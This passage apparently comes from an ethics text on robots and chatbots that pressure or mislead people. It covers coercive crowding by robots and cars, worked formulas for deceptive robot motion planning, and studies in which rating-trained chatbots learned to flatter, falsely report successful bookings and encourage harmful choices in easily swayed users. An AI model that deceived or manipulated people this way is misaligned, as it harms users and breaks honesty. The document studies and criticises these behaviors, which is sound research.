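How much time people lose by giving way depends on how they move. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide meets a person in a wheelchair 0.7 m wide on a sidewalk 1.2 m wide, so they can't pass each other. Someone on foot could step off the curb and back on in a couple of seconds, but the wheelchair user has to reverse to the last curb ramp. If the ramp is 25 m away and they move at 1 m/s, they lose 25 seconds getting there and another 25 returning. A planner whose human response model was learned from people on foot would predict a quick sidestep, so it would not make the robot back up.

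### Pressing a claim and making a threat

Many of these machines leave people with little choice, but whether that is coercion depends on what each side was entitled to beforehand. A red light leaves drivers with no reasonable alternative to waiting, yet the cross traffic doesn't coerce them by driving through on green, because it has the right of way.

Nozick's example of a slave owner shows why the baseline matters. The owner beats a slave every day, then proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because the slave should never be beaten at all. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal coerces someone if it leaves them no reasonable alternative and the other party has no right to make it. On this account, a prosecutor who leaves a defendant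 no reasonable alternative to a plea bargain doesn't coerce them if the prosecutor was entitled to bring the more serious charge anyway.

The same test distinguishes two of the messages at the train station. If someone is deliberately blocking a cleaning robot, its operator may well be entitled to call security, and saying so is a fair warning. But a passenger putting a suitcase into a locker is using the station as intended, and threatening to call security makes them worse off than they were entitled to be.

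The right of way entitles a car to go first, but not to hit someone who fails to yield. A driver with a green light must still brake for a pedestrian in the road. A car with the right of way may therefore take its turn by moving off when the path is clear, but not by threatening a collision. If the car would in fact brake, the threat is a bluff, but the operator is still coercing people who don't know this, because they face the same choice as if the threat were real.

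On this account, whether a car makes a threat by inching forward at a four-way stop depends on who arrived first. If the car did, it is showing that it intends to take its turn. If another driver did, the car is threatening them, because they must give up the turn they were entitled to or risk a collision.

Often, though, the two sides disagree about whose turn it is. New York's driver's manual gives priority to the car on the right when two cars stop at the same time at right angles. Only 4 of the 50 drivers in Yang and colleagues' experiment mentioned that rule, while 46 said they considered who arrived first. Most believed that a car going straight had priority over one turning left, whichever side it came from. A car that insists on its legal turn will seem to be threatening many of these drivers, even though it has the right of way. It should still give way when the other driver keeps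 coming, to avoid a collision.

Blocking a lane is usually less serious. When Wang and colleagues' simulated car slowed down to make the driver behind it change lanes, another lane was free, so the driver had a reasonable alternative and was pressured but not coerced. If the other lane is full, the driver can only follow at the car's speed. Drivers aren't entitled to an empty road, and they have to put up with a car that slows down to find an address. They have a stronger complaint about a car that slows down only to get them out of the way.

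Whether crowding is acceptable on a sidewalk also depends on the person. A robot that stops in the middle and waits inconveniences someone who can walk around it, but it may leave a wheelchair user with no way forward. If pedestrians are entitled to use the sidewalk without making room for delivery robots, the robot is making them give up something they have a right to. Its operator can't defend this by saying that people in the neighborhood usually step aside, since they may do so only because they learned that the robots wouldn't move.

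### The objection that human drivers do the same

Drivers routinely inch forward at intersections and squeeze into gaps, and traffic might stop if they didn't. Holding an automated car to a stricter standard can seem unfair, especially when its passenger is in as much of a hurry as other drivers.

Part of this objection is right. An automated car may take its turn, start moving when everyone else has stopped, and merge into a gap that is large enough. A passenger doesn't lose the right to go first by hiring a robotaxi. But human drivers do many things they shouldn't, so their habits don't show what is permissible. Ignoring someone else's turn, as the driver in New York did, is wrong whether a person or a computer is driving.

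A human driver who forces a merge may be injured if it goes wrong, but a delivery robot has nobody inside. A collision costs its operator some repairs and perhaps a lawsuit, while the person it hits bears the injury. In Camara and Fox's model, the side with more to lose from a crash yields more often. They note that this can make it rational to buy a heavy SUV, which encourages other road users to yield until they buy heavier vehicles too, and they suggest a tax or other penalty to discourage this. An operator that sends empty machines into crowded places gains the same kind of advantage.

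This difference is smaller for robotaxis. They carry passengers, and a serious crash could cost the company far more than it would cost most drivers, which could explain why its cars wait at intersections. But the company's loss is mostly financial. It can insure against that loss, spread it over a fleet and compare it with the money it saves on faster trips, but none of this reduces the pedestrian's injuries.

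Scale makes a bigger difference. An aggressive driver might crowd a few dozen people a day. If a company has 3,000 cars and each has 100 contested encounters a day, one software update changes 300,000 encounters a day. Suppose the update makes each car delay the other party by an extra half second per encounter. That is too short for anyone to complain about, but it adds up to almost 42 hours of other people's time every day. The engineers also make the choice in advance, without the hurry or bad temper that partly excuses a driver.

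A fleet can also learn which pedestrians to crowd. Camara and Fox expect future versions of their model to predict each pedestrian's behavior from age, sex or clothing, or by recognizing people the vehicle has met before. They warn that this could conflict with privacy and equality laws. A human driver may guess that an elderly person will wait, but a fleet could test that guess thousands of times and then act on it in every encounter.

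People also have fewer ways to resist a machine. Pedestrians stare at drivers partly to make them comply, and Rothenbücher and colleagues report an experiment in which staring made drivers stop more often. They saw no need to give robots "the look," because a machine follows its program. That is reassuring if the program always yields, but a stare won't stop a machine that has learned to press people. The pedestrian's only remaining option may then be to stand in front of it and rely on the brakes.

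Threats are one response to people who exploit a car that always stops. Millard-Ball describes two others that a city could adopt. It can remove crosswalks, put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, which keeps cars moving but takes space and freedom from pedestrians. Or it can turn busy streets over to pedestrians and have cars drop passengers off at the edge of the district. If the city does neither, automated cars will be slow wherever there are many pedestrians, and some passengers will find it quicker to get out and walk.

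## Deceiving people about where the machine is going

A robot can use a feint to get people to clear the way, misleading them about where it is going rather than pressuring them by crowding. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, define deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into believing the robot is not moving toward its actual goal. They plan it with the same observer model used to make motion legible.

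### Legible motion in reverse

The deceptive planner reverses the aim of the legible one and looks for the path that makes the robot's real goal least probable to someone watching:

minimize ∫ P(G_R | S→x(t)) dt

As before, G_R is the real goal and x(t) is the robot's position at time t. Every moment counts equally, whereas the legibility score gave earlier moments more weight.

Take the robot that starts at (0, 0), with possible goals at (1, 3) and (−1, 3), and suppose it is really going to the right-hand one. Swinging out through (0.6, 1) gave that goal a probability of 0.93. If the robot swings through (−0.6, 1) instead, it is 2.56 from its real goal and 2.04 from the decoy, so the probability of the real goal is

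1 / (1 + exp(5 × (2.56 − 2.04))) ≈ 0.07

If the robot then heads straight for its goal, the observer keeps favoring the decoy until the robot crosses the middle line at a height of 1.75. This path is 18 percent longer than the straight one, while the legible detour added 1.4 percent.

A feint therefore needs spare time. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, planned a vehicle's trip across Manhattan using real travel times and required at least an 80 percent chance of arriving by a deadline. With 40 minutes available, the vehicle first drove toward a decoy on the other side of the map. With 30 minutes, it took a shortest route, without any deception. A corridor robot's deadline gives it a motive to feint, but may also leave it no time to do so.

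The deception also depends on the observer expecting efficient motion. If the factor drops from 5 to 1, the real goal's probability on the deceptive path rises from 0.07 to 0.37. Savas and colleagues note that deception becomes impossible when the observer expects no efficiency at all.

### Three ways to hide a goal

Dragan and colleagues describe three strategies, each with its own objective. A robot that exaggerates picks a decoy and makes it as probable as possible:

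maximize ∫ P(G_decoy | S→x(t)) dt

With two goals, making the decoy look likely is the same as making the real goal look unlikely. With more than two, the choice of decoy matters. In a test with four goals and 240 participants, Savas and colleagues compared their planner with a rule that heads for the decoy nearest the real goal. That rule produced the same path as driving with no attempt to deceive, and it fooled significantly fewer people than the planner did.

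A robot that switches points first to one goal and then to another:

maximize ∫ P(σ(t) | S→x(t)) dt

Here σ(t) is the goal the robot indicates at time t. In the standard version, the robot indicates the decoy in the first and third quarters of the motion and the real goal in the second and fourth.

A robot that stays ambiguous keeps the two goals equally likely for as long as it can:

minimize ∫ |P(G_R | S→x(t)) − P(G_other | S→x(t))| dt

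In the example, the machine drives straight up the middle, between the decoy and its real goal. Turning off at a height of 2 makes the path 8 percent longer. The method still works when the decoy moves. In *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), the robot stays on the line midway between the moving decoy and its real goal until it commits to the goal.

Exaggeration and ambiguity match what the military strategists Bell and Whaley call "showing the false" and "hiding the true," a distinction that *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) adopts. If deception means causing a false belief, an ambiguous robot doesn't deceive the people it leaves undecided, but it does deceive some others. When Dragan and colleagues showed people a robot moving straight up the middle, a surprisingly large number were very confident that it was heading for one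 particular side.

### What people do, and what fools them

Dragan and colleagues asked six novices and a professional animator to draw paths for a disc on a screen, to find out how people would deceive. Everyone drew a straight line when asked for a typical path. When asked for a deceptive one, they exaggerated the path toward a decoy goal in 67 percent of cases, switched between goals in 14 percent, and kept the path ambiguous in about 5 percent. In another 7 percent, they moved the disc directly to the decoy before turning to the real goal. Some had the disc circle the decoy first, which they described as "hovering."

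To test whether such paths work, the next experiment had 234 people online each watch part of one path and guess the goal. The novice's, the animator's and the planner's paths all fooled significantly more people than a straight line did. Viewers recognized the true goal of the planner's smooth curve sooner, and near the end 65 percent of them named it correctly. The hovering path, which the planner can't produce, fooled people longest.

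In a comparison of the three strategies with 313 people, exaggeration was the most deceptive, followed by ambiguity and then switching. The model had predicted that exaggeration would deceive people most, because it makes observers confidently wrong instead of unsure.

The method also worked in an experiment with 120 people, in which a robot arm reached for one of two bottles. Many explained away what they saw. For example, when the arm turned back toward its real target, some decided that it was only adjusting its angle to grasp the other bottle. In a companion study, six people used their own arms to deceive, and three exaggerated their movements as the planner does. Another went directly for the wrong object, reasoning that exaggeration would make an opponent in a game suspicious.

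The people guessing in these experiments had nothing at stake. A pedestrian who has to choose where to step may be more careful, but has less time to think.

### After the first trick

In the sixth study, 12 people played a game against the robot. They had to predict which of two bottles it would take, then grab that bottle first. After two practice rounds without deception, the robot feinted. Participants then rated it a better adversary and trusted it less. They also found it more engaging, but that result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

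Seven of the 12 participants thought the robot had deceived them on purpose. Two thought a programmer had designed the motion by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way. One participant who saw the trick as deliberate trusted the robot as much as before, because it had broken no rule. Others agreed that it had broken no rule but trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

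In the last study, 51 people guessed the robot's goal in six rounds and saw the true answer after each. In the first round, exaggeration fooled everyone and ambiguity fooled about 40 percent. By the sixth, exaggeration fooled significantly fewer people than ambiguity. When there are only two goals, anyone who notices that the motion always points to the wrong one can work out the robot's real goal.

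To prevent this, Dragan and colleagues had the robot mix lies with honest motion. Suppose the robot lies with probability q, and a person scores 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who trusts the motion scores (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q on average, and someone who assumes the opposite scores 2q − 1. At q = 1/2 both averages are zero, so neither strategy helps the person guess.

A robot that lied in the first round and then chose at random whether to lie fooled people most often over the six rounds, partly because it happened to lie in four of them. People also kept believing it, but Dragan and colleagues expect its advantage to fade over many more rounds. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses observers who learn. If half of a robot's motions are lies, its honest motions also become useless to the people watching.

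### False signals about the world and about the machine

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, sorts robot deception by what the false signal is about. One type, external state deception, concerns the world outside the robot. EEDesignIt's *Do Robots Lie?* describes an example from a driving simulation, where a robotic assistant falsely warns of police ahead as participants rush a dying friend to a hospital. Danaher thinks the rules for human lies apply unchanged to external state deception.

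A robot engages in superficial state deception when it suggests an ability or feeling it lacks, and in hidden state deception when it conceals one it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. Critics such as Sherry Turkle object to simulated feelings because the robot feels nothing. Danaher replies that behavior is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, so a robot that consistently acts like a friend is not deceiving anyone. On his view, hidden state deception is the serious kind, and it amounts to betrayal in a close relationship.

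Since Danaher counts a robot's intentions as facts about the robot, a feint falls under both headings. It displays an intention the robot doesn't have and conceals the one it does. Danaher's defense of superficial signals doesn't cover a feint, because that defense requires consistent behavior and the robot's next movement contradicts the feint. The charge of betrayal fits less well, because Danaher places self-driving vehicles among "thin" relations, like those between a shop and its customers, where special duties of loyalty don't arise. A care robot that walks the same person to lunch every day might be different.

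A moving machine that looks more capable than it is can also endanger people nearby. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) warns that false appearances of ability can make people overestimate a robot and trust it too much. If a delivery robot has painted eyes that seem to look at people, a pedestrian may think it has seen them and step in front of it.

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's categories on 498 people, each of whom read one story. Approval scores could range from −100 to 100, and deceptiveness scores from 0 to 100.

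| Story | Approval | Deceptiveness | Said only the robot deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | 22.7 | 62.4 | 79% |
| A robot that can't feel complains to a co-worker about getting sore | −39.3 | 60.4 | 75% |
| A cleaning robot secretly films a guest in a rented house | −74.6 | 78.3 | 20% |

People considered the first two robots about equally deceptive but approved only of the one that spared someone pain. Most readers of the filming story also blamed someone other than the robot, usually the owner. That supports Danaher's advice to ask whose motives a robot's signal really serves. But the survey can't separate the effect of Danaher's categories from the effect of those motives, because it used only one story per category. People might have approved much more of a robot that concealed a camera in order to call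 an ambulance. Saving an operator ten seconds doesn't excuse a feint in the same way.

### Deception for the person's own good

Shim and Arkin argue in *Other-oriented Robot Deception* that social robots should deceive people only for those people's benefit. They collect examples of humans doing this, such as a German nursing home with a fake bus stop outside, so that residents with Alzheimer's who wander off can wait there safely. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* also discusses deceiving dementia patients to protect them, but leaves open whether good intentions justify giving a robot the ability to deceive.

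Shim and Arkin tested a milder deception on 34 older adults, who sorted pills while answering ten memory questions. A small humanoid robot or a screen reacted to each answer, and for half the participants it sometimes treated wrong answers as right. These participants reported less frustration, time pressure and effort.

The deceived participants didn't do any better. They averaged 5.3 correct answers, against 6.6 for those given honest feedback, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Shim and Arkin suggest that the deceived participants were more engaged, but lower effort could also mean they weren't trying as hard. The false feedback was only about the memory questions. False feedback about the pills, however kindly meant, could have left someone with the wrong medicine.

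Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, asked 100 members of the public about this risk, comparing deceiving an older adult who was sorting pills with letting a child win at Connect Four. When the adult and child were both doing badly, people were significantly less willing to accept deception about the pills than about the game. When each had made just one mistake, the difference was not quite significant. Twenty-two ethics experts, who applied formal theories instead of giving their own opinions, reached the same result for serious mistakes under four of five theories. A person who gets half the pills wrong has the greatest need for both comfort and the truth.

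Shim and Arkin asked participants whether a robot may misrepresent information to help people. The average answer was 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, close to undecided. Acceptance rose slightly when they asked about a specific situation.

### Tricks that people enjoy

Turkish ice cream vendors hold out a cone on a long rod and pull it away several times before letting the customer have it. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that does the same. It bounces the cone sideways, twists it, sweeps it away in large arcs, circles it around the person's hand and waves it out of reach. Magnets let the cone and rod come loose in a collision. Each of 91 participants received one plain handover and one with tricks.

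The tricks made the handover more enjoyable and engaging but lowered people's ratings of the robot's reliability, ethics, transparency, benevolence and safety. Halving or doubling the length of the routine made no significant difference to these ratings. People who managed to take the cone felt no safer than those who didn't, so failing to take it does not explain the lower safety ratings. Only the group with the longest routine would have paid more for ice cream served with tricks ($9.87, compared with $4.59 without).

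Kim and colleagues hadn't told participants to expect deception, so the participants had not agreed to a game. At a real stand, customers can watch the vendor tease someone else before deciding whether to join the line. Such agreement removes most of the moral objection, but people may still lose trust, which also fell in the bottle game. A hospital that uses the same robot for games in the children's ward and deliveries in the corridors should consider that the games may reduce trust in the robot when it makes deliveries.

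### A feint that saves someone

Suppose a pallet is sliding off a high rack in a noisy warehouse and will land on a worker in three seconds. The worker is wearing ear protectors and can see a robot but not the pallet. They won't hear a spoken warning, and a flashing light would make them look at the robot instead of moving. If the robot lurches forward as if to drive into them, they will jump back.

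The worker survives because they believe something false for a second. They lose nothing they would want to keep, and no honest signal would have worked in time, so it is hard to see what they could complain about. A rule against all deception, even in this case, would protect the robot's record for honesty but let the worker die.

In situations like this example, the robot could often get the same result without a feint by actually driving to that spot, slowly enough to brake if the worker stayed put. The worker might still wrongly think that the robot wouldn't stop, but would be right about where it was going. The robot needs a false goal only if it mustn't go to that spot, perhaps because it is carrying a tank of solvent that the pallet could burst.

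The robot's sensors will also make mistakes. If false alarms were as common as in the loading-bay example, the robot would needlessly trick ten people for each one it rescued, and all of them would remember it suddenly driving at them.

The observer model gives a rough idea of what this does to later signals. If a worker thinks that a share q of the robot's swings point to the wrong goal, a swing that used to make them 93 percent sure now leaves them with a probability of

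0.93 × (1 − q) + 0.07 × q

If a robot feints once in 10,000 encounters, the true loss is negligible, but workers don't know the true rate. Someone who has met the robot five times and been fooled by one feint might reasonably estimate q at 0.2, which lowers the probability to 0.76, below the 0.81 that an ordinary straight path gave before the feint.

Distrust can also make people move the wrong way. When the corridor robot moves to one wall to show which side it will take, a person who suspects a trick may step toward the same wall. A controller that relies on people reacting normally would not account for this. Even people who have just stopped paying attention to the robot's motion will move out of its way later than they otherwise would, so the robot will have to brake more often.

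This kind of damage may last. The University of Michigan reports on an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which a robot made mistakes and then tried to repair people's trust. After three mistakes, none of its strategies fully restored its trustworthiness. George Mason University describes related research in which people reacted to a sociable robot's mistakes much as they would to a betrayal. Both experiments were about mistakes, and deliberate tricks may do more harm. In the bottle game, trust seemed to fall further among people who thought the feint was intentional, though the groups were tiny.

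A rescue justifies losing some trust, particularly if the robot explains afterward what it did and why, but a shorter wait in a corridor does not. The operator gains a few seconds, while the people who work there lose a signal they use to stay out of the way. They may also become wary of other companies' robots, which they can't easily distinguish from this one.

### Misleading people by accident

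A robot can mislead people just as badly without planning to. Suppose a strip of water lies across the floor in the two-goal example, at height 1, from −0.6 to 1.4. The path around the left end is 3.73 long and the path around the right end is 3.76, so a planner that minimizes distance goes left. Someone across the room who can't see the water sees the same swing through (−0.6, 1) as in the deliberate feint, and the probability of the real goal is again 0.07. Going around the right end would raise that probability to more than 0.99 and make the path less than 1 percent longer.

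Dragan and colleagues note that a robot able to plan deceptive motion can also measure accidental deception and avoid it. It can calculate how likely its real goal would seem to an observer along each planned path, and choose another path if that probability stays low. The calculation has to use what the observer can see, because a person standing next to the water would expect the detour and wouldn't be misled. For the car that slows briefly and then speeds up, the equivalent check would compare its apparent and actual arrival times.

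Deception can also arise from an ordinary reward, without a designer asking for it. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied robots whose objectives people must infer from the robots' actions. In their example, a robot and a person set a table in two turns, and each can carry up to two plates per turn. Both want as many plates on the table as possible, but each would rather the other carried them. The robot's reward is the number of plates on the table minus 0.2 times the square of the number it carries each turn. The person's reward has the same form, with 0.25 in place of 0.2.

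If the person knows the robot's reward, the robot brings two plates each turn. It scores 4 − 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.4, and the person scores 4. If the person has to infer the reward and trusts that the robot isn't trying to influence them, the robot brings one plate and then stops. The person concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two, so the table gets three plates instead of four. The robot now scores 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person scores 3 − 1 = 2.

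Losey and Sadigh write that misleading actions "naturally emerge" when robots model people as trusting. They think this could help get people who rely too heavily on a robot to do more themselves. But the robot's reward doesn't limit misleading actions to such cases. A designer could detect the problem by comparing what the person comes to believe with the truth. In one version of the example, the person's average estimate of the robot's carrying penalty is 0.67, more than three times the true value. The designer can't call the deception accidental after seeing that figure and releasing the robot anyway.

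## Chatbots that meet a target by changing the user

Developers often give chatbots targets that depend on a person, such as a good rating, a confirmed purchase or a conversation without a complaint. The half-meter rule could be met by either party moving. Similarly, a chatbot can earn a thumbs-up by serving the user better or by changing what the user believes, wants or reports, because a rating depends on both the reply and the user who judges it. If an airline's website rejects a booking, for example, the chatbot can find another flight, or it can tell the user that the booking went through. Nobody has to program the second method, just as nobody had to program the driving planner to cut in front of people.

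### Two users and two replies

Suppose many people tell a chatbot that they have no savings and want to quit their jobs tomorrow. Of these users, 98 percent are steady and 2 percent are easily swayed. A candid reply explains the risks, and a flattering one calls the plan brave. The table gives the chance that each reply earns a thumbs-up.

| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Steady user | 80% | 30% |
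| Easily swayed user | 40% | 90% |

A chatbot that gives everyone the same reply does far better with candor, which earns a thumbs-up 79 percent of the time, against 31 percent for flattery. But easily swayed users may write differently, perhaps by asking the chatbot to decide for them. A chatbot that flatters only those users scores

0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 ≈ 0.802

compared with 0.792 for candor alone. The extra percentage point comes entirely from encouraging people to do something they may regret.

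Training can produce this gain by trial and error. Suppose the chatbot starts by flattering 10 percent of both easily swayed and steady users, and the developer trains each new version to imitate the replies that got a thumbs-up. In 1,000 conversations with easily swayed users, the 900 candid replies get 360 thumbs-up and the 100 flattering ones get 90. Flattery therefore makes up 90 of the 450 replies that the next version imitates, or 20 percent. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, so after five rounds these users get flattery about 87 percent of the time. Steady users approve of 30 percent of flattering replies and 80 percent of candid ones, so each round multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.8, and after five rounds fewer than one reply in a thousand is flattering.

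The chatbot doesn't have to be sure whom it is talking to. If q is the probability that someone who writes in a certain way is easily swayed, flattery earns more thumbs-up when

0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q)

which holds whenever q is above one half. Almost half of the people it flatters could be steady users who happen to write the same way.

### The 2024 experiment with simulated users

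Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran this kind of training on language models. They mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been trained for safety. In each round, it talked with users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The conversations started from 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

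In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate it badly when it mentioned the error. After training, it changed some users' beliefs by telling them that the booking had succeeded. It tried to change what others wanted, for example by asking whether they were sure about going to New York in that weather. In a second setting, users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage users who told it, as they might a therapist, that they were tempted by drugs or violence. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

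The researchers then divided the users in the therapy setting into two kinds, like those in the example above. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to those users and advise the others appropriately. The background stories described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without those descriptions. When the model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so a chatbot can learn to exploit people without stating an intention to do so.

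Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model, also behaved much worse after this training. But all the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic, because those users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly. The experiment shows what training on ratings selects for if some users respond this way, but not how many real users do.

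### Ratings from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

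Meta's engineers ran into a similar problem with their social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that people often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is thanking them and saying good night. A model that predicts thumbs-up therefore favors flattery, so Meta used such models only to help rank candidate replies. In a separate failure, training one version of the chatbot exploited errors in a model that predicts users' preferences. That model chose the new version's replies over the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but a measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9 percent.

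Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Distortion of beliefs was the most common risk, and it was severe in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

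Ratings were still above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, for instance after sending a message it had written for them. Ratings can reflect regret, but someone who still holds the false belief has no reason to complain. The comparison is limited because most of these users had asked for validation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more candid reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a standard preference model, which predicts the replies people prefer and is used to train chatbots. On 360 artificial prompts, it neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged the problematic replies, so it may be a safer target than raw ratings.

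### Experiments with human participants

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models from late 2025. The researchers randomly labeled a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better suited to the participants than the rest. Afterward, participants said whether they had noticed any promotion and which books it favored. The last column gives the average share of their guesses that were right, counting people who noticed no promotion as zero.

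| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Persuasion changed the choice of nearly half the people who would have picked a non-sponsored book if sponsored books had merely been listed first (34.4 of every 73.2). A seller who looked only at the usual measures would have seen nothing wrong. Participants enjoyed the chatbots more than the search engine, and when offered a dollar in place of the book, they kept the book about equally often in every group. Few noticed any promotion.

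Openly sponsored persuasion worked better than hidden persuasion, so secrecy doesn't explain the effect. In the *AI Watchdog* (2026) experiment, participants flag manipulative messages, and the researchers separately record whether participants comply with those messages. Some of the persuasion may have been harmless, such as an appealing description of an appealing book. The chatbots had instructions to sell, so the experiment measures what they can do when instructed, which may differ from what they would learn to do from ratings.

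*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by Google DeepMind, measured how often a model used manipulative tactics separately from whether they worked. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. About two thirds discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. The rest read cards that favored one side. The researchers told the model to use tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in half of the conversations, and in the other half gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive.

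In the policy discussions, the model used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 percent of replies when told to use them and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal. Yet both versions changed people's views on policy about equally often, and more often than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. The number of manipulative sentences is therefore a poor guide to how much people will change their views. Nor does a change of view show that someone was manipulated, because good arguments also change people's minds.

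Results in one setting are weak evidence about another. The model was most persuasive about investments and least persuasive about supplements. On supplements, the version with only a goal strengthened people's existing views less often than the cards did. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) likewise found no stable tendency to manipulate in leading models. Manipulation about a model's own future actions depended mainly on the rewards on offer and how permissive the user was, while manipulation about factual claims depended most on how difficult it was. Chatbots can also influence decisions with higher stakes than those about a book. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered people toward harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions about tactics.

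### Earlier preferences or later ones

At the end of the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which books the chatbot had promoted and let them reconsider. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points from about a third, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The others kept a choice that the chatbot had helped them make. It isn't obvious how much their approval counts, since the same conversation may have produced it.

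Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write a person's evaluation of a system's action as R_θ, where θ stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, so someone has to decide which θ to use when evaluating those actions.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob scores each showing at −100 before he becomes a believer and +100 afterward. Suppose the system shows them ten times and doing nothing scores zero. The total is −1,000 by his earlier preferences and +1,000 by his later ones. If each showing is scored by the preferences Bob has at that moment, only the first is negative, and the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. A thumbs-up is closest to scoring by later preferences, because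 the user gives it after the reply has had its effect.

Judging the system by the user's earlier preferences can trap people, though it seems the obvious remedy. If Bob already believes in the conspiracies when the system starts, the system will keep him that way and pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Using earlier preferences can even favor changing someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

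Making the system ignore the future doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead can't carry out a long campaign to change someone, but it also has no incentive to avoid clickbait, because the harm comes later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and find serious flaws in all of them. The most cautious one allows an influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except doing nothing. They also point out that the same numbers could apply to a welcome change. If the system played Bob difficult music that he disliked at first and came to love, few people would object.

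The numbers don't show how the change came about. If it depends on a false belief, we don't have to choose between the earlier and the later person's preferences. A user who wrongly thinks a flight is booked wants a seat both before and after the conversation, and doesn't have one. It is harder to judge a case where someone comes to want something different without being wrong about any fact. Telling people how a system influenced them and asking again, as the book experiment did, provides some evidence, but it can't settle the matter because Bob the believer might approve of the whole process.

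### From conversation to motion

If an operator trains a fleet of delivery robots to arrive on time without complaints, the robots may learn to crowd people who never complain, such as children and tourists, and to wait for everyone else. The average complaint rate would be very low despite the crowding.

A distance is harder to fake than a rating, however. When a frightened person flattens against the wall, the gap really is 0.70 m, whatever they believe. A user who wrongly believes they have a seat on the plane can give the same thumbs-up as one who has it. But chatbot users can at least rate the conversation, while a pedestrian can't rate a passing delivery robot, because the rating usually comes from the customer waiting for the package.

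A chatbot can also give reasons. Someone who doubts its advice can ask for evidence, look elsewhere and decide later, so it makes sense to ask whether the reasons were true and relevant. A moving machine influences people mostly by giving cues and making it harder to refuse, and a person in a corridor has a second or two to respond, so it matters more whether the cue was true and how hard it was to refuse.

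A single encounter with a robot in a corridor rarely changes what people want, since they still want to reach the other end, but repeated encounters over months might. People whom the robots keep crowding may come to prefer the stairs, and a survey of those who still use the corridor would then find them content.

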